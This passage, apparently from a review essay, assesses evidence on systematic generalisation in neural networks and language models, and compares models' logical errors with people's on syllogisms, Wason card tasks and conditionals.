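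Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that the network had succeeded in the original test on a very similar query, "ch surround ch after ch thrice". They compare the network to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". A simpler explanation is that the network may never have handled this pattern properly. The original query uses only one colour, so mistakes about order don't show, and both the right and wrong groupings give six blue circles.

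The most serious failures involved rules outside the training range, where every rule produced between two and eight circles. When Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "thrice" with other numbers of repetitions, the network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times. It also could not learn to write a colour just once, so the difficulty wasn't the length of the answer. It even failed to copy the translations of such phrases when they were among the study examples. The researchers also trained a new network without rules of length four, and it could not reliably use those rules afterwards, even though its training data included shorter and longer ones.

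Woydt and colleagues found similar problems. In 179 of the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network during training, the combination of rules had already occurred in training under different words. A network could therefore do well by recognising familiar rules and matching the new words to them. Even so, it got only 41% of the answers right in the worst of these languages, where it repeatedly treated the word for "twice" as "thrice". The only study example with "twice" also contained "thrice", but other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear. Woydt and colleagues tested the version trained to err a fifth of the time, which would account for a score of about 80% but not one as low as 41%.

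Neither re-test gave the new queries to people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. They are very probably right about repeating a colour four or nine times, since anyone who can count can do it. This is less clear for the 100 random queries, because people got about a fifth of the original queries wrong and some of the new ones may be harder.

### How systematic are people?

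Lake and Baroni's average of 80.7% leaves out some poor performance. They excluded five of their original 30 participants for missing questions whose answers were on the screen. They also discarded another 13% of the data, from stages in which a participant had failed to reproduce the study examples after three attempts. These are sensible precautions in an online experiment, but they mean the average describes people who were paying attention and had learned the examples.

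Nam and McClelland (2021), in *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, studied how people learn an abstract rule from brief instruction. They used a simplified form of Sudoku, in which each row, column and three-by-three box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. Participants had to fill one marked cell. For example, the marked cell must contain a 3 if its row still needs a 3 and every other empty cell in that row already has a 3 in its column or box. The 271 participants, who had little or no Sudoku experience, followed a tutorial that gave a single example of this reasoning without stating it as a general rule. They then did 25 practice puzzles, with an explanation after each mistake.

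Only 88 of the 271 participants learned to solve the puzzles consistently. Those 88 mostly learned within ten puzzles and could apply the method to puzzles unlike the ones they had practised. Using new digits made no measurable difference. Switching from rows to columns at first reduced their accuracy to about 85% and slowed them from roughly 20 seconds to 24, but both effects soon faded. Most of the successful participants could also give a valid explanation of their method. Many of the others had narrowed the answer to two digits and guessed between them.

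People who had taken algebra in high school solved about ten more of the 89 puzzles than those who hadn't, and the difference for geometry was similar. Of the 40 people who had taken neither subject, none learned to solve the puzzles consistently. This doesn't prove that the courses taught people to reason systematically, since people who are good at such puzzles may also be more likely to take mathematics. The two courses together accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores.

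If people need years of schooling to follow abstract rules reliably, needing special training doesn't by itself make a network unlike them. Lake and Baroni similarly suggest that children may become more systematic with practice, although they accept that children don't learn from a long series of artificial grammars. But the 1988 argument relied on simpler abilities that don't require algebra, such as understanding "Mary loves John" after learning to understand "John loves Mary". Nam and McClelland's results show that people are not always systematic with unfamiliar puzzles, but they don't explain how people become so systematic with ordinary sentences.

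### What kind of training or design helps?

Training a neural network on the parts alone does not seem to be enough for it to combine them well. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) used a task that combined three kinds of rule, which set the feature to attend to (such as the colour red), a logical condition (such as "both") and the finger to press. There were four rules of each kind, giving 64 combinations. People practised four of these and then got 84% right on new ones. Networks with no earlier training got 23%, about what guessing would give. Training on single rules raised this to 32%, and training on pairs of rules raised it to 71%. Practice at combining rules may have made the difference, although the pairs were also closer to the final task.

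Recent work with images suggests that the variety of combinations matters more than the amount of data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied how many values each concept could take and how many combinations appeared in training. With colour and shape, for example, this could mean adding more colours or showing more of the possible colour and shape pairs. Accuracy dropped by 27–95% on new combinations, and more data of the same kind did not fix this. Networks did better when the training data covered more values or more combinations, even when the total number of images stayed the same.

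This fits the SCAN result in which accuracy rose with each set of added "jump" commands. But variety doesn't always help. The MLC network's original training favoured short rules. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the network with rule lengths spread evenly between two and eight, it struggled to generalise at all. GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, was not reliably systematic either, despite its enormous and varied training data. It scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is poor evidence about current models.

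Another approach builds the desired behaviour into the network. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) substantially improved SCAN results with a network that processes the arrangement of words separately from their meanings. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) introduced a vision model whose design favours compositional generalisation. The researchers trained more than 5,000 existing vision models for comparison and report that theirs generalises significantly better with few extra weights. Such a design can supply the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

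The weakness of this approach is that designers have to know in advance what should generalise. Nam and McClelland trained a network for Sudoku on the same narrow range of puzzles that people had practised. The network used the same weights for every cell in the grid and solved puzzles in new positions almost perfectly, but it solved none when the digits changed. It could handle new digits after the researchers modified it to use the same weights for every digit. Successful human participants could handle both changes and needed far fewer examples. The modified network reached their level with only 25 different puzzles, but had to process puzzles 40,000 times in total.

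Even a network with well-organised representations may fail on new combinations. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports consistent evidence that networks represent information in terms of parts and their roles, and raises the question of why they still generalise so poorly. One possible answer is that they develop such representations only for combinations in their training data. Lake and Baroni found something similar in 2017 in the network that failed on "jump". The verbs "run", "look" and "walk" appeared in many combinations during training, and the network's internal vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction. "Jump" appeared only on its own, and its closest match had a similarity of only 0.15.

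## Do language models cope with unfamiliar versions of a problem?

Researchers test commercial language models by taking a problem that models usually solve and changing a convention or a surface detail, such as the order of the alphabet or the numbers in a story, while keeping the method of solution the same. They use this approach because they can't withhold chosen examples from a commercial model's training data, as they can when they train a small network themselves. A model should do about as well as before if it has learned the method, but worse if it relies on similar problems in its training data.

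A drop in accuracy on a new version of a problem is good evidence that a model copes poorly with unfamiliarity only if the new version is no harder than the old one and the model has understood the change. People may also do worse on unfamiliar problems, so a claim that models differ from people needs results from both.

### Addition in base 9

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and we carry at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, we first add 7 and 5, which makes twelve, or one nine and three left over. We write 3 and carry 1, then add 2 + 3 + 1 to get 6. The answer is 63, rather than 62 as in base 10. Anyone who understands column addition only has to change the number at which they carry.

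Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and three other models 1,000 two-digit addition problems in each of five bases. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It seemed able to count in base 9, since it correctly named the number after a given one 90% of the time. It did better in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74%), which are common in computing. Base 16 is further from base 10 than base 9 is, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than the size of the change.

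Language models also did worse on unfamiliar versions of 11 tasks. In one, GPT-4 had to judge whether the first four moves of a chess game were legal. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4 got 87.8% right with the usual starting position but only 53.6% when the knights and bishops had swapped places, even though it could always say where the swapped pieces were. In another task, it had to predict the output of short computer programs. Its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when the programming language numbered the items in a list from 1 instead of 0.

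But GPT-4 did more than recite sums it had memorised. Its 38.6% accuracy is far above chance, since guessing would almost never produce the right answer to a two-digit sum. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, it got 88.4% right in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. So few examples probably couldn't have helped so much unless the model already had most of a general method for addition. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They didn't test people, but they expected that people could adapt to the new conditions given enough time.

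These scores are weak evidence about current models because GPT-4 is old. Later training methods haven't always removed the problem, at least in small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. On problems whose rules contradicted ordinary facts, the larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36%. The paper describes the models as consistently falling back on memorised knowledge. This is a little too strong, since both models still answered more than a third of the problems correctly.

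### School mathematics with new numbers

A smaller change keeps the conventions of arithmetic and replaces only the details of the story. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates. A program then filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each problem. They also made a harder set by adding a remark that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer.

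In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The researchers tested 25 models. The results for four of them show how much the size of the drop varied:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
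|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models match problems to similar ones in their training data instead of reasoning formally. Their evidence from changing the names and numbers in problems is weaker than it first looked. A model that gets 95% of problems right in the long run could easily score 92 or 97 on a particular set of 100, but their statistical test treated the score on the original problems as exact. They later agreed that their results would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but did not accept those assumptions.

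*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison on 20 models, using a method that allows for differences between individual problems, and found a significant drop in only eight. The new problems also tended to use larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the drop in several models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued against this explanation because Gemma2-9B adds numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. Among the models that still showed a drop, some had trouble with arithmetic and others lost track of which value belonged to which variable. Only two seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

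The drops in accuracy caused by irrelevant remarks are too large to be due to chance, but some of the problems are unfair. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation. A person who expects every detail of a school problem to matter could easily subtract the donated items, as the models did. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. When a problem asked what some items cost now and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices. Without results from people on the same problems, nobody can tell how many of these mistakes only models make.

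### Analogies in a reshuffled alphabet

Researchers did test people in a dispute over letter-string analogies. If abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? Most people say ijkm, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, outperformed the average of 57 university students on most kinds of letter-string problem. They concluded that GPT-3 had developed an ability to reason by analogy without being trained to do so.

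Critics suspected that the model had learned from similar puzzles online. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), gave GPT-3 and people the same kinds of problem with the alphabet in a random order. Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), ran a larger version with 263 people and three GPT models. They moved between two and 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols. When e and m swap places, for example, m comes after d and e comes after l. So if abcd changes to abcm, ijkl should change to ijke.

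On the simplest problems, people were about equally accurate with every alphabet and got 75% right overall. The models' accuracy fell sharply as the alphabet became less familiar, and they averaged between 35% and 49%. The gap was smaller on harder problems, in which the second string also differed in form, for example by running backwards or doubling each letter. People got 36% of these right and GPT-4 got 27%. People also did much worse on these problems when symbols replaced letters, so they coped well with a strange alphabet only when the analogies were easy.

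Lewis and Mitchell found a clearer difference with grids of digits. Each grid follows a pattern, with one digit missing, which the solver has to supply. In the original problems the gap was always at the bottom right, and GPT-4 got 81% right and people 71.5%. With the gap in a random position, GPT-4 got 47.7% and people 77.1%, even though GPT-4 could say where the gap was. GPT-4 probably did better with the gap at the end because the answer was then the next item in the text, which is what language models learn to predict. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models, so GPT-4 could apply the patterns to unfamiliar contents.

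In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the reshuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, since the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. In their experiments, people again did better than GPT-4 alone, but a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people. It used the code to look up the letters' positions and worked out the analogies itself.

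This is a good reason not to blame the original failure on analogy alone. It doesn't prove that counting was the whole problem. The researchers told the ordinary version of GPT-4 to give only an answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first, which might account for some of the improvement. Webb and colleagues also accept that people don't need to write a program to count letters. If GPT-4 did form the analogies as people do, it still counted letters in a quite different way.

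*Evaluating the Robustness* didn't include reasoning models either. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, describes a later experiment in which Claude 3 did as well as people on one analogy task involving word meanings, while GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not. The survey rightly warns against concluding much from a single task.

### Puzzles that grow

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. It reported that accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size, even though these models can write out thousands of words of working before they answer, which should make them better at applying a familiar method to a larger problem.

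One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a disk can never go on top of a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other N − 1 on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves required, then

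M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1 = 2^N − 1

Three disks take seven moves, eight take 255 and 15 take 32,767. The method is the same each time.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test didn't distinguish reasoning from writing out a very long list. A model can produce only so much text, so it might have the method but run out of room to list every move. When the *Comment* asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one. The test was preliminary, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorized. But the result shows that failure to list every move isn't evidence that a model lacks the method. A person who knows the method could also make a slip in 255 moves.

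A second objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which a group has to cross a river in a small boat without leaving certain people together. Some of the larger versions had no solution, so it made no sense to count a model's answer as a failure. This is a serious flaw in those results, but neither it nor limits on answer length explain why the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, collapsed on a smaller version that can be solved in 11 moves.

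A third possible explanation is bad luck. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, and a long answer gives it more chances to choose badly. The Apple researchers tested this by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token. It still collapsed on every puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, and in Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, it collapsed at four blocks instead of 30. Randomness therefore wasn't the main cause of the failures, but the size at which a model collapses can't be a fixed limit on its reasoning, because changing how it chooses tokens can greatly change that size.

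*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas other puzzles require a search through many possible moves. This explains how a model could get through more than 100 moves of one puzzle and fail on a much shorter one. The failures on short puzzles therefore remain evidence of weak planning. The best reading of the dispute is that *The Illusion of Thinking* found real failures in models from 2025 but lumped several different kinds together.

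### How much do small models tell us?

All these tests are limited because nobody outside the companies can be sure which problems are new to the models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy. The researchers could then control how test problems differed from the training data.

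They varied three things, namely the rules the model had to apply, the length of the problem and the format of the prompt. The model learned to write out steps that worked on problems like those in training, but it failed when the rules, lengths or formats were new. The researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training data. (Whether written steps reflect the process that produces an answer is a separate question.)

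The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce convincing steps without learning a method that works more widely. It doesn't show that every large model has done the same. Large models use the same basic design but are trained on many more kinds of problem, and variety sometimes helps networks generalise. Lake and Baroni's experiments also show why we shouldn't infer too much from one training method. The same kind of transformer failed on the "jump" commands after ordinary training but handled nearly all of them after meta-learning.

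The school mathematics results support the same conclusion. Changing the names and numbers in the problems lowered Gemma2-9b-it's score by about eight points and GPT-4o's by almost nothing. But GPT-4o lost about 32 points when the problems contained irrelevant remarks. Researchers can use small models to learn how a failure can arise, but they have to test a particular large model to know whether it has the same failure.

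### Games without instructions

The most demanding recent test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Earlier versions asked for the answer to a fixed visual puzzle. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the new version tests whether a system can adapt as it interacts with an unfamiliar environment. A model has to explore a game, infer its rules and goal, and plan its actions without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Unlike addition in a different base, where a known method still applies, these games require the model to work out what the problem is.

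The ARC Prize Foundation reports that people can solve all the game environments in its ARC-AGI-3 test. When the test was released in March, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, the program that connects the model to the game and controls what the model can remember.

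The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its score on the standard harness at maximum effort.

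OpenAI had already found in July that memory made a large difference. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official harness.

Astra's 62.7% is the right score for comparing it with its rivals, because the standard harness is the same for every company's models. The 99.9% result is arguably closer to a fair comparison with people, since people keep their memories while they play. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the gap between it and Astra's 99.9% should not be treated as progress between models. TNW admits that its early coverage made this mistake.

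Even the lower score is strong evidence that a language model can find and use rules it hasn't been told. GPT-4's failures in 2023 no longer support the claim that such systems can only repeat familiar solutions. A developer could still train a model on many invented games, much as Lake and Baroni trained their network on invented languages. That training would help explain where the ability came from, but the model would still have to discover the rules of each new game.

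It is harder to say whether Astra finds those rules as people do. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. This sounds like the symbolic thinking Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, but people might learn a game by trying things and noticing what happens, without writing down its rules. Astra also differed from people in its impressive efficiency, needing fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. Because it solved almost every level, there are few mistakes to compare with theirs.

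## Do language models make the same logical errors as people?

Shared mistakes are usually better evidence of similar reasoning than shared right answers, because most problems have many wrong answers and few right ones. Psychologists have recorded for decades which mistakes people make on simple logic problems, so researchers can give models the same kinds of problems and see whether the models make the same mistakes.

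### Arguments with believable conclusions

The argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, because its premises establish only that roses and flowers both need water. But it is easy to accept because all three sentences are true. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives another argument of the same form: "All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects."

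An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, so a valid argument can have a false conclusion if a premise is false. For example, "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk" is valid.

A syllogism is an argument in which two premises link three categories. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard in which people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. People also rejected some valid syllogisms because the conclusion was unbelievable, but this effect was weaker. Belief bias is one kind of content effect, in which a problem's subject matter influences an answer that should depend only on the problem's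 logical form.

### Four cards and a rule

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a different test, now known as the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to check the rule?

The answer is D and 7. The D card breaks the rule if its other side is anything but a 3, and the 7 card breaks it if its other side is a D. The 3 card can't break the rule, because the rule doesn't say that only D cards have a 3. Most people choose D but wrongly prefer 3 to 7. Usually, fewer than 10% of people choose the right pair, according to *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026). Lampinen and colleagues cite research in which even academic mathematicians got less than half of such problems right.

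People do much better with a familiar social rule. Suppose each card represents a drinker, the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Many more people correctly check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, although these cards correspond to D and 7 in the version with letters and numbers.

Some psychologists think people reason better about social rules because humans evolved a mental mechanism for them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a more general explanation might work, since language models also do better with realistic rules and have no such mechanism built in. The evolutionary explanation could still be right for people. If evolution made people good at reasoning about social rules, their writing would contain plenty of good reasoning about them, and a model could learn from that.

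### What early models had in common with people

Lampinen and colleagues gave syllogisms, card problems and an easier kind of inference to five language models and nearly 1,000 people in the UK. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, are now several generations old. (The first version of the work had no human participants. The researchers recruited them in 2023.)

In the easy problems, people and models chose the ending of a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." The options were "seas are bigger than puddles," which is true, and "seas are smaller than puddles," which follows from the premise. Both people and models usually chose the ending that followed from the premise, and believability made no significant difference to their accuracy.

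Believability made a large difference with syllogisms. People and all five models did better when the believable answer was also the logical one, mostly because they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Models also did better on the card task when the rule was realistic, though for two of them the advantage fell just short of statistical significance. Most people did no better than guessing on the card task, even with realistic rules. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, and only when the rule was realistic.

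Even among syllogisms of the same type, the same ones tended to be hard for both people and models. Models were also less confident about syllogisms that took people longer, with confidence measured as the gap in probability between the model's chosen answer and the next best.

Their mistakes on the cards were less alike. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentioned, such as D and 3. Models did this less often but more often chose an irrelevant card, such as F. This might mean that people and models approached the task differently, but the models' mistakes also changed somewhat when the researchers scored their answers another way.

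### Errors that have nothing to do with belief

In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) compared four sizes of PaLM 2 with 139 people on all 64 types of syllogism. The premises support a conclusion in 27 of these types, and the right answer to the other 37 is "nothing follows". The syllogisms were about groups with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so prior beliefs did little to help or hinder reasoning.

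On the 27 types of syllogism that have a valid conclusion, people got about 50% right and the best model about 75%. The types on which the models did badly were also hard for people, but the larger models solved some that most people got wrong. They still made several of the errors that people make most often. For example, from "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. Only 3% of people gave the valid conclusion, which is that some chemists (the bakers) are not artists.

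The order of the terms also affected people and models in the same way. If the first premise goes from artists to bakers and the second from bakers to chemists, both tend to give a conclusion that starts with artists.

The finding that larger models are more logical than people is seriously limited because the researchers left 37 of the 64 types of syllogism out of the main comparison. The correct answer to those 37 is "nothing follows", which the models almost never gave, so they got nearly all of them wrong. If the researchers had counted all 64 types, the best model would have scored only about a third. People also tend to avoid that answer, but much less than the models did. The models' failure to give it was partly due to how the researchers asked, because another method could draw it out.

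Eisape and colleagues also compared the language models with mReasoner, a program that implements the theory of mental models. Given "some artists are bakers" and "some bakers are chemists", the program might construct an example in which one person is all three and conclude that some artists are chemists. If it then searches for a counterexample, it can replace that person with two people, an artist who bakes and a baker who is a chemist, and withdraw the conclusion. The larger PaLM 2 models answered more like versions of the program that often searched for counterexamples, even when the researchers compared only the wrong answers.

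This evidence is suggestive, but the comparison assumed that language models use the same strategies as people. The researchers did not test whether theories based on mental rules or probabilities would fit the models' answers equally well.

### Belief bias in newer models

Some newer models still show a strong belief bias when they have to answer immediately, but much less when they write out their reasoning first. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on syllogisms whose conclusions were either true or false in the real world, such as "some dogs are canines" and "some dogs are cats". These are the scores of the two models that they examined most closely:

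| Argument and conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen2.5-32B, written steps | Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | Qwen3-14B, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |

To measure the content effect, the researchers took the advantage that plausibility gives on valid arguments and the advantage that implausibility gives on invalid ones, and averaged the two. For Qwen2.5-32B's immediate answers, this is

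½ × [(100 − 60.9) + (98 − 67.5)] ≈ 35 percentage points

Writing out reasoning steps reduced the effect of a conclusion's plausibility on judgments of validity to about 10 points. In Qwen3-14B, it reduced the effect from 21 points to less than two. When Qwen3-14B answered immediately, its main error was rejecting valid arguments with implausible conclusions, whereas people more often accept invalid arguments with plausible conclusions.

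Poddar and colleagues compared 14 models and found several with almost no belief bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B got at least 98% right whether or not logic and belief agreed. At the other extreme, they measured a bias of 47 points in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model.

The 47-point figure is probably weak evidence of belief bias. The researchers counted nonsense conclusions, such as one about zimons and glorps, as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 problems on which they classed logic and belief as agreeing were invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 classed as conflicting. A program that rejected every argument would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, so it would appear to have a 52-point belief bias even though it ignored whether the conclusions were believable. Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like this program, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments.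 The two models with a reversed bias accepted too many arguments, which would make the bias appear to run the other way. None of this affects the result for the best models, because they got nearly every problem right in both groups.

Abe and colleagues tested nine models on the card task, and all nine did better on rules about what people must or must not do than on arbitrary rules. Qwen3-14B, for example, got 97.5% right on the first kind and 52.5% on the second. People show a similar difference, though they scored far lower on arbitrary rules in earlier experiments.

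Abe and colleagues also used negation to work out why models choose the wrong cards. Wason thought people look for cards that could confirm the rule. Later researchers proposed that people pick the cards the rule mentions, which is known as matching bias. These explanations make different predictions for a rule such as "if a card has an odd number on one side, then the other side is not a capital letter". A card with a capital D could break this rule, so someone looking for confirmation should avoid it. People still tend to choose it, as matching bias predicts, and in this case the choice is correct.

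Like people, at least one model was more likely to choose the right card when the rule mentioned it. On "must" rules without negation, gpt-oss-20b chose the right card for the second half of the rule 55% of the time. This rose to 95% when only the second half was negative, which made the mentioned card the right one. But some of the stronger models made almost no mistakes on "must" rules. On arbitrary rules, the reasoning models' occasional wrong choices tended to be cards that the rule did not mention, so matching bias can't explain all of the models' errors.

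Language models don't share every human bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models pairs of business decisions that differed only in an irrelevant detail. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, clearly ran in the same direction as in people. When a problem described the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain, the models' choices shifted in the opposite direction from people's. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases. The study used only five test problems for each bias, so the results for individual biases are uncertain.

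Confirmation bias was among the biases that leaned the opposite way in Kraishan's test, but *DERELAB* (2026) reports significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, although extended reasoning suppressed it in Qwen3-32B. *DERELAB* tested whether models revise a belief when they receive conflicting evidence, whereas Kraishan tested choices in business scenarios. Both results may be right, because a model could easily show the bias in one setting and not the other.

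### What people mean by "if"

People also draw conclusions that a strict logician would not, because they consider why someone said something. If a neighbour says "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50", you will probably assume that you won't get the money unless you mow the lawn. But in standard logic the sentence is false only if you mow the lawn and don't get paid, so it would still be true if the neighbour gave you $50 for some other reason.

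"If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" has the same grammatical form, but nobody infers from it that there's no pizza if you're not hungry. The speaker is telling you that there is pizza, and mentions hunger to explain why you might want to know. The table shows when "if A, then B" is true under each reading.

| A | B | Standard logic | Lawn reading | Pizza reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
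| True | False | False | False | False |
| False | True | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | True | False |

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of sentence on 25 models and 313 people. The participants spoke Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish, with about 78 per language. In the most important problems, the if-clause was false. For example, Mary said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but he did not mow it. The expected answer to whether Paul got €50 was no. In the pizza version, John was not hungry, and the expected answer to whether there was pizza was yes.

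People gave the expected answer about 88% of the time for sentences like the one about the lawn and 57% for those like the one about the pizza. Most models interpreted both kinds of sentence the same way. Twelve models, including GPT-5, followed standard logic, which leaves open whether Paul got the money or the pizza exists. Eight others treated every "if" as "only if". One of them, Llama 3.3, gave the expected answer to 97% of the lawn problems and 17% of the pizza problems. Its average score was close to people's, even though it interpreted both kinds of sentence the same way. Models designed for reasoning did no better overall than the others.

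Human answers are a weaker standard for the pizza sentences, because 43% of them also differed from the expected ones. A model that doesn't infer that there is pizza may therefore agree with many individual people. People as a group treated the two kinds of sentence differently while most models did not, which is better evidence of a difference between them. The researchers tested the models in late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

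It would also be odd to call people's reading of the lawn sentence a logical error, because they understood what the speaker probably meant. A model that sticks to standard logic would misunderstand many ordinary conversations. Morosi and colleagues suggest that models favour literal meanings because they didn't learn language by using it in the real world. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, which doesn't easily account for the eight models that always read "if" as "only if", a nonliteral reading.

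### What does a shared error prove?

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for belief bias in language models. The models may copy it from people, since the training text contains bad arguments that people accepted because they liked the conclusions. Or models and people may develop the same bias for similar reasons. Most of what people hear and read is believable, so relying on believability usually helps people reach true conclusions, and it also helps models predict the next word.

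Bertolazzi and colleagues also suggest that models learn little about the difference between validity and truth from ordinary text, because valid arguments there usually have true premises and so rarely have false conclusions. They did not test this explanation.

Researchers could separate these explanations by controlling what a network reads. They could train one network on correct arguments about an invented world, nearly all with true premises, and another on correct arguments that often have false premises. Neither network would have any human mistakes to copy. If only the first developed a belief bias, the lack of valid arguments for false conclusions would be the likely cause. If neither did, but a third network developed the bias after human mistakes were added to its training text, imitation would be the better explanation. Lampinen and colleagues proposed the general approach of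 changing a model's training to find the source of the bias, but didn't carry it out.

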